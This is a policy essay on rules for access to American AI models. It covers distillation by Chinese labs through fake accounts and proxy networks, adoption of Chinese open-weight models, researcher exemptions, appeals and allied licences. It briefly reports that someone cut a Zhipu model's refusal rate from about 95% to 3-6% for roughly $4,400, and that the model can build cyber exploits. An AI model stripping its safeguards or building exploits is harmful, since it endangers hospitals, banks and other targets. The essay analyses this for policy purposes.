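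Some companies have banned people for unwelcome research. Around the end of 2023 Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that the generator would reproduce scenes from films. He opened two more accounts and lost those too. Distillers also open new accounts after a ban, so a rule against doing so needs some way to tell researchers from distillers. In March 2024 more than 300 people, many of them AI researchers, signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith research from bans and lawsuits.

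People who rely on anonymity, such as a journalist with leaked documents or a dissident abroad, may reasonably not want a company to hold their passport photograph alongside a record of their questions. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents through a contractor. Someone who worries about this can run an open-weight model on their own machine without telling anybody. The smaller models fit on a personal computer, and most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026).

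### Are access rules driving developers to Chinese models?

Critics of access rules warn that developers who can't easily get American models will use Chinese ones. Many American companies already do. Two House committees investigated how and why for seven months and published their *Joint Investigation Report* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) on 20 November. Among other things, they examined whether American companies have to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

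The committees studied three companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and had spent at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each. It said that replacing one of them, which was part of a larger system, could take up to six months, but that it could drop most of the others almost immediately.

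The third company, Anysphere, makes the coding tool Cursor. It built Composer 2, a model it sells under its own name, on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. The public learned this only after an outside developer noticed. A Cursor employee later said that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into the Chinese base model, according to Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026).

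*Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports the committees' finding that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository of open models over a year. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. On OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to many companies' models, 60% of the tokens requested from the United States in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026).

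None of these figures measures market share well. Automated systems can download the same file many times, and OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare models, so both numbers may overstate how much ordinary businesses use Chinese models. But the committees warn that spending data from services like OpenRouter could "drastically understate" use, because it leaves out companies that run models on their own servers. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid Chinese developers nothing.

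These three companies are American and could buy Claude, GPT or Gemini, so access rules can't explain why they chose Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner attribute adoption to cost, customisation and performance close to the frontier. The company behind Lindy, an American AI assistant, announced that it was replacing Claude Sonnet with DeepSeek V4 Flash and moving work to "cheaper intelligence" where its tests allowed, according to the Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*. Curt Meinhold, a technology executive in North Carolina, told The Journal that more than 90% of users don't need Mythos or Fable and only want "something good enough".

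A rough calculation shows how large the price difference can be. Suppose a company handles 80,000 exchanges a day, as Airbnb's assistant does, and each takes 2,000 tokens of output:

At $15 per million tokens: 80,000 × 2,000 × 365 ÷ 1,000,000 × $15 = $876,000 a year

At DeepSeek V4 Pro's spring price of $3.48: about $203,000 a year

The company would save about $673,000 a year, while the most expensive ownership review that the Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited costs $4,500. The real saving is often smaller because American companies also sell cheaper models, but a routine check would still cost little by comparison. A programmer who spends $20 a month would save only about $15 with the cheaper model, so a week's wait for approval could easily be a stronger reason to switch than the price.

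Fear of losing a model altogether may influence larger customers more than routine checks do. A company that has downloaded Qwen can keep using it whatever Washington or Alibaba later decides. Anthropic's customers had no such protection in June, though nobody has published figures on how many left because of it. But the next version of a Chinese model may come on worse terms. The House committees say some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

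Price therefore explains most of the shift among American companies so far. Access rules probably matter more abroad, where developers may be unsure whether they can get an American model at all. Price matters a great deal there too. A congressional advisory body credits low cost for Chinese models' lead in worldwide usage rankings, China Economic Review reports.

The committees' chairmen also want to bar some Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Developers who sell to the government would then have to replace models that work. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* compares such restrictions to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices and reduced choice at home while Chinese carmakers took over markets elsewhere. The comparison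 is a good warning about import barriers, but it applies less well to rules on who may use Claude, which leave American developers free to choose a Chinese model.

### Exporting American AI while restricting it

The government also wants more foreigners to use American AI. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating a programme to export American AI in complete packages of chips, models, security and applications. Even in its April memo against distillation, the White House promised to keep helping American companies make frontier AI "broadly accessible to users worldwide", as Fudan University notes.

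The two aims conflict most obviously over reliability. A health ministry that builds its records system on an American model needs to know the model will still be available next year. Since Commerce's June order, Chinese companies can point out that even customers in allied countries lost Fable without notice.

They also conflict over particular countries. Southeast Asia and the Gulf are growing markets where Chinese companies compete hard. The Washington Post's *In AI race vs US, China eyes victory in lower prices* mentions a $20 billion "smart city" in Malaysia with an AI research centre backed by Chinese technology firms, and Saudi Arabia's work with ByteDance and Huawei. But because BIS fears diversion, it now requires licences for advanced chips sent to five countries, including Malaysia. So the Malaysian customers the export programme should attract are among those who face the most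 questions.

Open-weight models create a third conflict. The House chairmen want a national effort to build American models that companies can download and adapt, which would give American developers an alternative to Qwen. Chinese labs could download those models too. They would see the full probabilities for every token, which aren't available through an API and which make some kinds of distillation more efficient. Chinese labs would gain little from models about as good as their own, but if the American models were much better, the government would be helping to give away some of the capabilities it accuses those labs of extracting.

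Washington can reduce the first two conflicts by restricting particular companies instead of whole countries or nationalities. For example, a rule could bar Alibaba and its subsidiaries without making a Malaysian hospital wait. The third conflict is harder to avoid because nobody can control who downloads a published model.

### Do the rules protect the public or the incumbents?

Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai think the campaign against distillation mainly protects the leading American companies. They argue that a company that spends billions on a model earns less if a competitor can get similar abilities cheaply, so it asks the government to defend its position. They expect Chinese labs to respond by investing more in their own research. After the House committees wrote to DoorDash, Chinese industry experts warned that such inquiries would raise costs for American companies and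 consumers, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash*, 2026).

American labs do have the commercial interest that the Fudan scholars describe, and rules with high fixed costs would help them against smaller firms. But that interest doesn't explain everything they do, since Anthropic gives up revenue when it refuses Chinese customers and distillers. A company also has good reason to object to stolen cards and fake identities, even if it wants to hold off competitors too. The scholars' argument is much stronger against general bans on training on a model's outputs than against rules that punish fraud.

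Sokhansanj argues that broad new rights over a model's answers would let frontier labs learn from everyone else while stopping others from learning from them. Academic projects have depended on learning from other models' answers from the start. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University built Alpaca, an early open model, by fine-tuning on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated for less than $500. Sokhansanj would allow sanctions on unlawful access but wants the harm studied before Congress adopts anything stronger.

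Technology companies have campaigned for open models too. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter that Microsoft (2026) also published, argues that open weights keep prices down and stop customers from being locked into one provider. Both companies would profit from open models, since anyone who runs one needs chips and often a cloud service. The letter defends open models in general, so it doesn't settle whether access rules for closed models should be stricter.

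Cloud companies worry more about penalties. If the government puts a lab on the Entity List, its American suppliers have to screen customers for the lab's affiliates. According to Just Security, this burden is real, and blocking sanctions would go further, affecting payments, hosting and licences. They would also raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on the lab's published models. Anysphere could face such questions if the government froze Moonshot's assets, even though it had lawfully downloaded Moonshot's model months earlier.

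Just Security nevertheless thinks the security stakes justify urgent action. In July, Anthropic's head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, said that American models were six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones and could have been a year to 18 months ahead without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). On his figures, distillation has shortened the American lead by three to 12 months. Anthropic has an interest in this estimate, and it can't be confirmed because there is too little public evidence on how much extraction contributes.

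The case for urgency is clearer in cyber security, where mistakes may be impossible to undo. The House committees report that Zhipu's newest open-weight model can build complete cyber exploits on its own, at a level comparable to a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Somebody reduced the Zhipu model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. If answers from American models helped to train such a model, lax access would harm hospitals and banks as well as AI companies. But the committees don't show how much of the model's skill came from those answers, and Zhipu would presumably have reached the same level later without them.

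People who think a few months' delay would prevent serious attacks will accept a good deal of inconvenience for honest users, while those who think Chinese labs would reach the same capabilities almost as quickly despite the restrictions will not. Both groups have reason to want rules that burden honest developers less but work equally well against large campaigns.

### Allowances for small users and older models

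A provider could let each account use its best models up to a monthly limit before asking for identification. This would spare students and hobbyists, and it would protect some anonymous use. The limit also determines how many accounts an operator needs. Alibaba's operators made over 151 million exchanges with Claude from May to July, or about 50 million a month:

| Exchanges allowed per month without a check | Accounts needed to match Alibaba's rate |
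|---|---|
| 100 | About 500,000 |
| 1,000 | About 50,000 |
| 10,000 | About 5,000 |

A limit of 10,000 exchanges would barely hinder a proxy network with 20,000 accounts, about the size of one that Anthropic found. A limit of 1,000 would force the network to more than double in size, but many programmers who use coding agents every day would also exceed it. A limit of 100 would require checks on almost anyone who does serious work. No limit would stop a team that needs only a few thousand answers from collecting them.

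Exempting weaker models gives up less protection. A lab has little reason to risk a fraudulent account for a model it can match with a free download, although it may still want an American model's style or its answers in a particular field. Hedlin reports a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills. A provider could therefore drop the check on a closed model once an open one performs as well, which might happen within a year of release. BIS tried something similar in its 2025 rule on weights, but relied on the amount of computing used in training. Test results would be a better guide, though a developer could lose protection for a model's strongest skill if the tests measured only average performance.

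### Exemptions for researchers

Researchers need permission to do things that would get other customers banned, such as sending thousands of near-identical prompts, trying to break safeguards and training small models on the answers. A provider or an independent body could approve a project, record who is responsible for it and protect its accounts from automatic bans.

Operators of fake accounts would try to use this route, as they already have with Anthropic's educational and security research programmes. A lab can also gain access through a real university. The team from Singapore and Tencent published its research openly, but a secret arrangement between a lab and a professor would look much the same from outside.

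A cap on how much data each project can collect limits the damage. A project limited to 100,000 exchanges of 2,000 tokens each would collect 200 million tokens, or 1% of the fine-tuning data used for Olmo 3. That could still help a lab in one narrow field. Providers could require researchers to disclose who funds them, and ask projects that train models on the answers to keep those models on university machines. Researchers would lose some independence, because a provider could refuse projects that might embarrass it. An independent body should therefore decide which projects to approve, or at least hear complaints about refusals.

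### Appeals

Chhabra said in July that Anthropic was closing "millions of accounts per week" for facilitating distillation. That is far more than the tens of thousands of bans the company has reported elsewhere, so he may have been counting automated sign-ups that never became working accounts. If he meant working accounts and 1% of the closures were mistakes, 10,000 honest customers would lose access for every million accounts closed.

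Letting banned customers appeal to a human reviewer could correct many such mistakes with a fairly small loss of security. In the earlier example of a detector with a second check, a provider banned about 1,000 honest customers along with 20,520 fraudulent accounts. If every honest customer appealed, along with one in ten of the fraudulent accounts, reviewers would receive about 3,050 appeals. If they wrongly accepted 5% of the fraudulent appeals, they would reopen about 100 fraudulent accounts.

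Explaining a ban is risky because it can teach operators of fake accounts what to avoid. A provider could give the customer the general reason, such as links to other accounts, and show the details only to an independent reviewer. Speed matters most to a business whose product has stopped working, so the provider could restore limited access within a day to a customer that proves its identity. Most operators of fake accounts would not want to prove theirs.

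Developers also can't rely on the courts for a fair process when the government blocks a model, because Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the usual rules on judicial review of federal agencies. After the June order, Anthropic asked for a legal process for blocking models that would be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). One option is to let an emergency order take effect immediately but expire after two weeks unless the government persuades a judge, who could read secret evidence in private, to extend it. The government might still lose a case it should have won, and a dangerous model would then return to general sale.

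### General licences for allies

A general licence lets anyone who meets its conditions go ahead without applying. If Congress gave BIS power over remote access, BIS could issue one for customers in allied countries, so that a German carmaker would have no more paperwork than an American one. Applying for a licence can be slow. In 2019 the code-hosting company GitHub restricted the accounts of developers in Iran to comply with US sanctions, and it did not get a licence to restore full service until January 2021.

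A licence based only on where a customer connects from would be easy for distillers to evade. Most of the accounts in Moonshot's relay scheme appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, and Japan would be on any American list of allies. The licence should depend on where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, although shell companies would still sometimes get through. Providers should have to keep enough records to show that they checked.

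Any list of allies also offends the countries left off it. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 excluded Poland, a NATO member, from its most favoured group, and the Polish government objected. BIS could avoid this by licensing every country except those in Country Group D:5. That would do much more to promote exports of American AI, but BIS would then depend almost entirely on providers to detect front companies in places such as Malaysia and Thailand.

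When the government lists a lab, Just Security recommends wind-down periods to limit disruption. These should cover the lab's honest customers and suppliers, such as an American firm that needs six months to replace one of the lab's models, but not the lab's own access to American models. At the average rate of Alibaba's operators from May to July, a 30-day wind-down of that access would allow about 50 million more exchanges.
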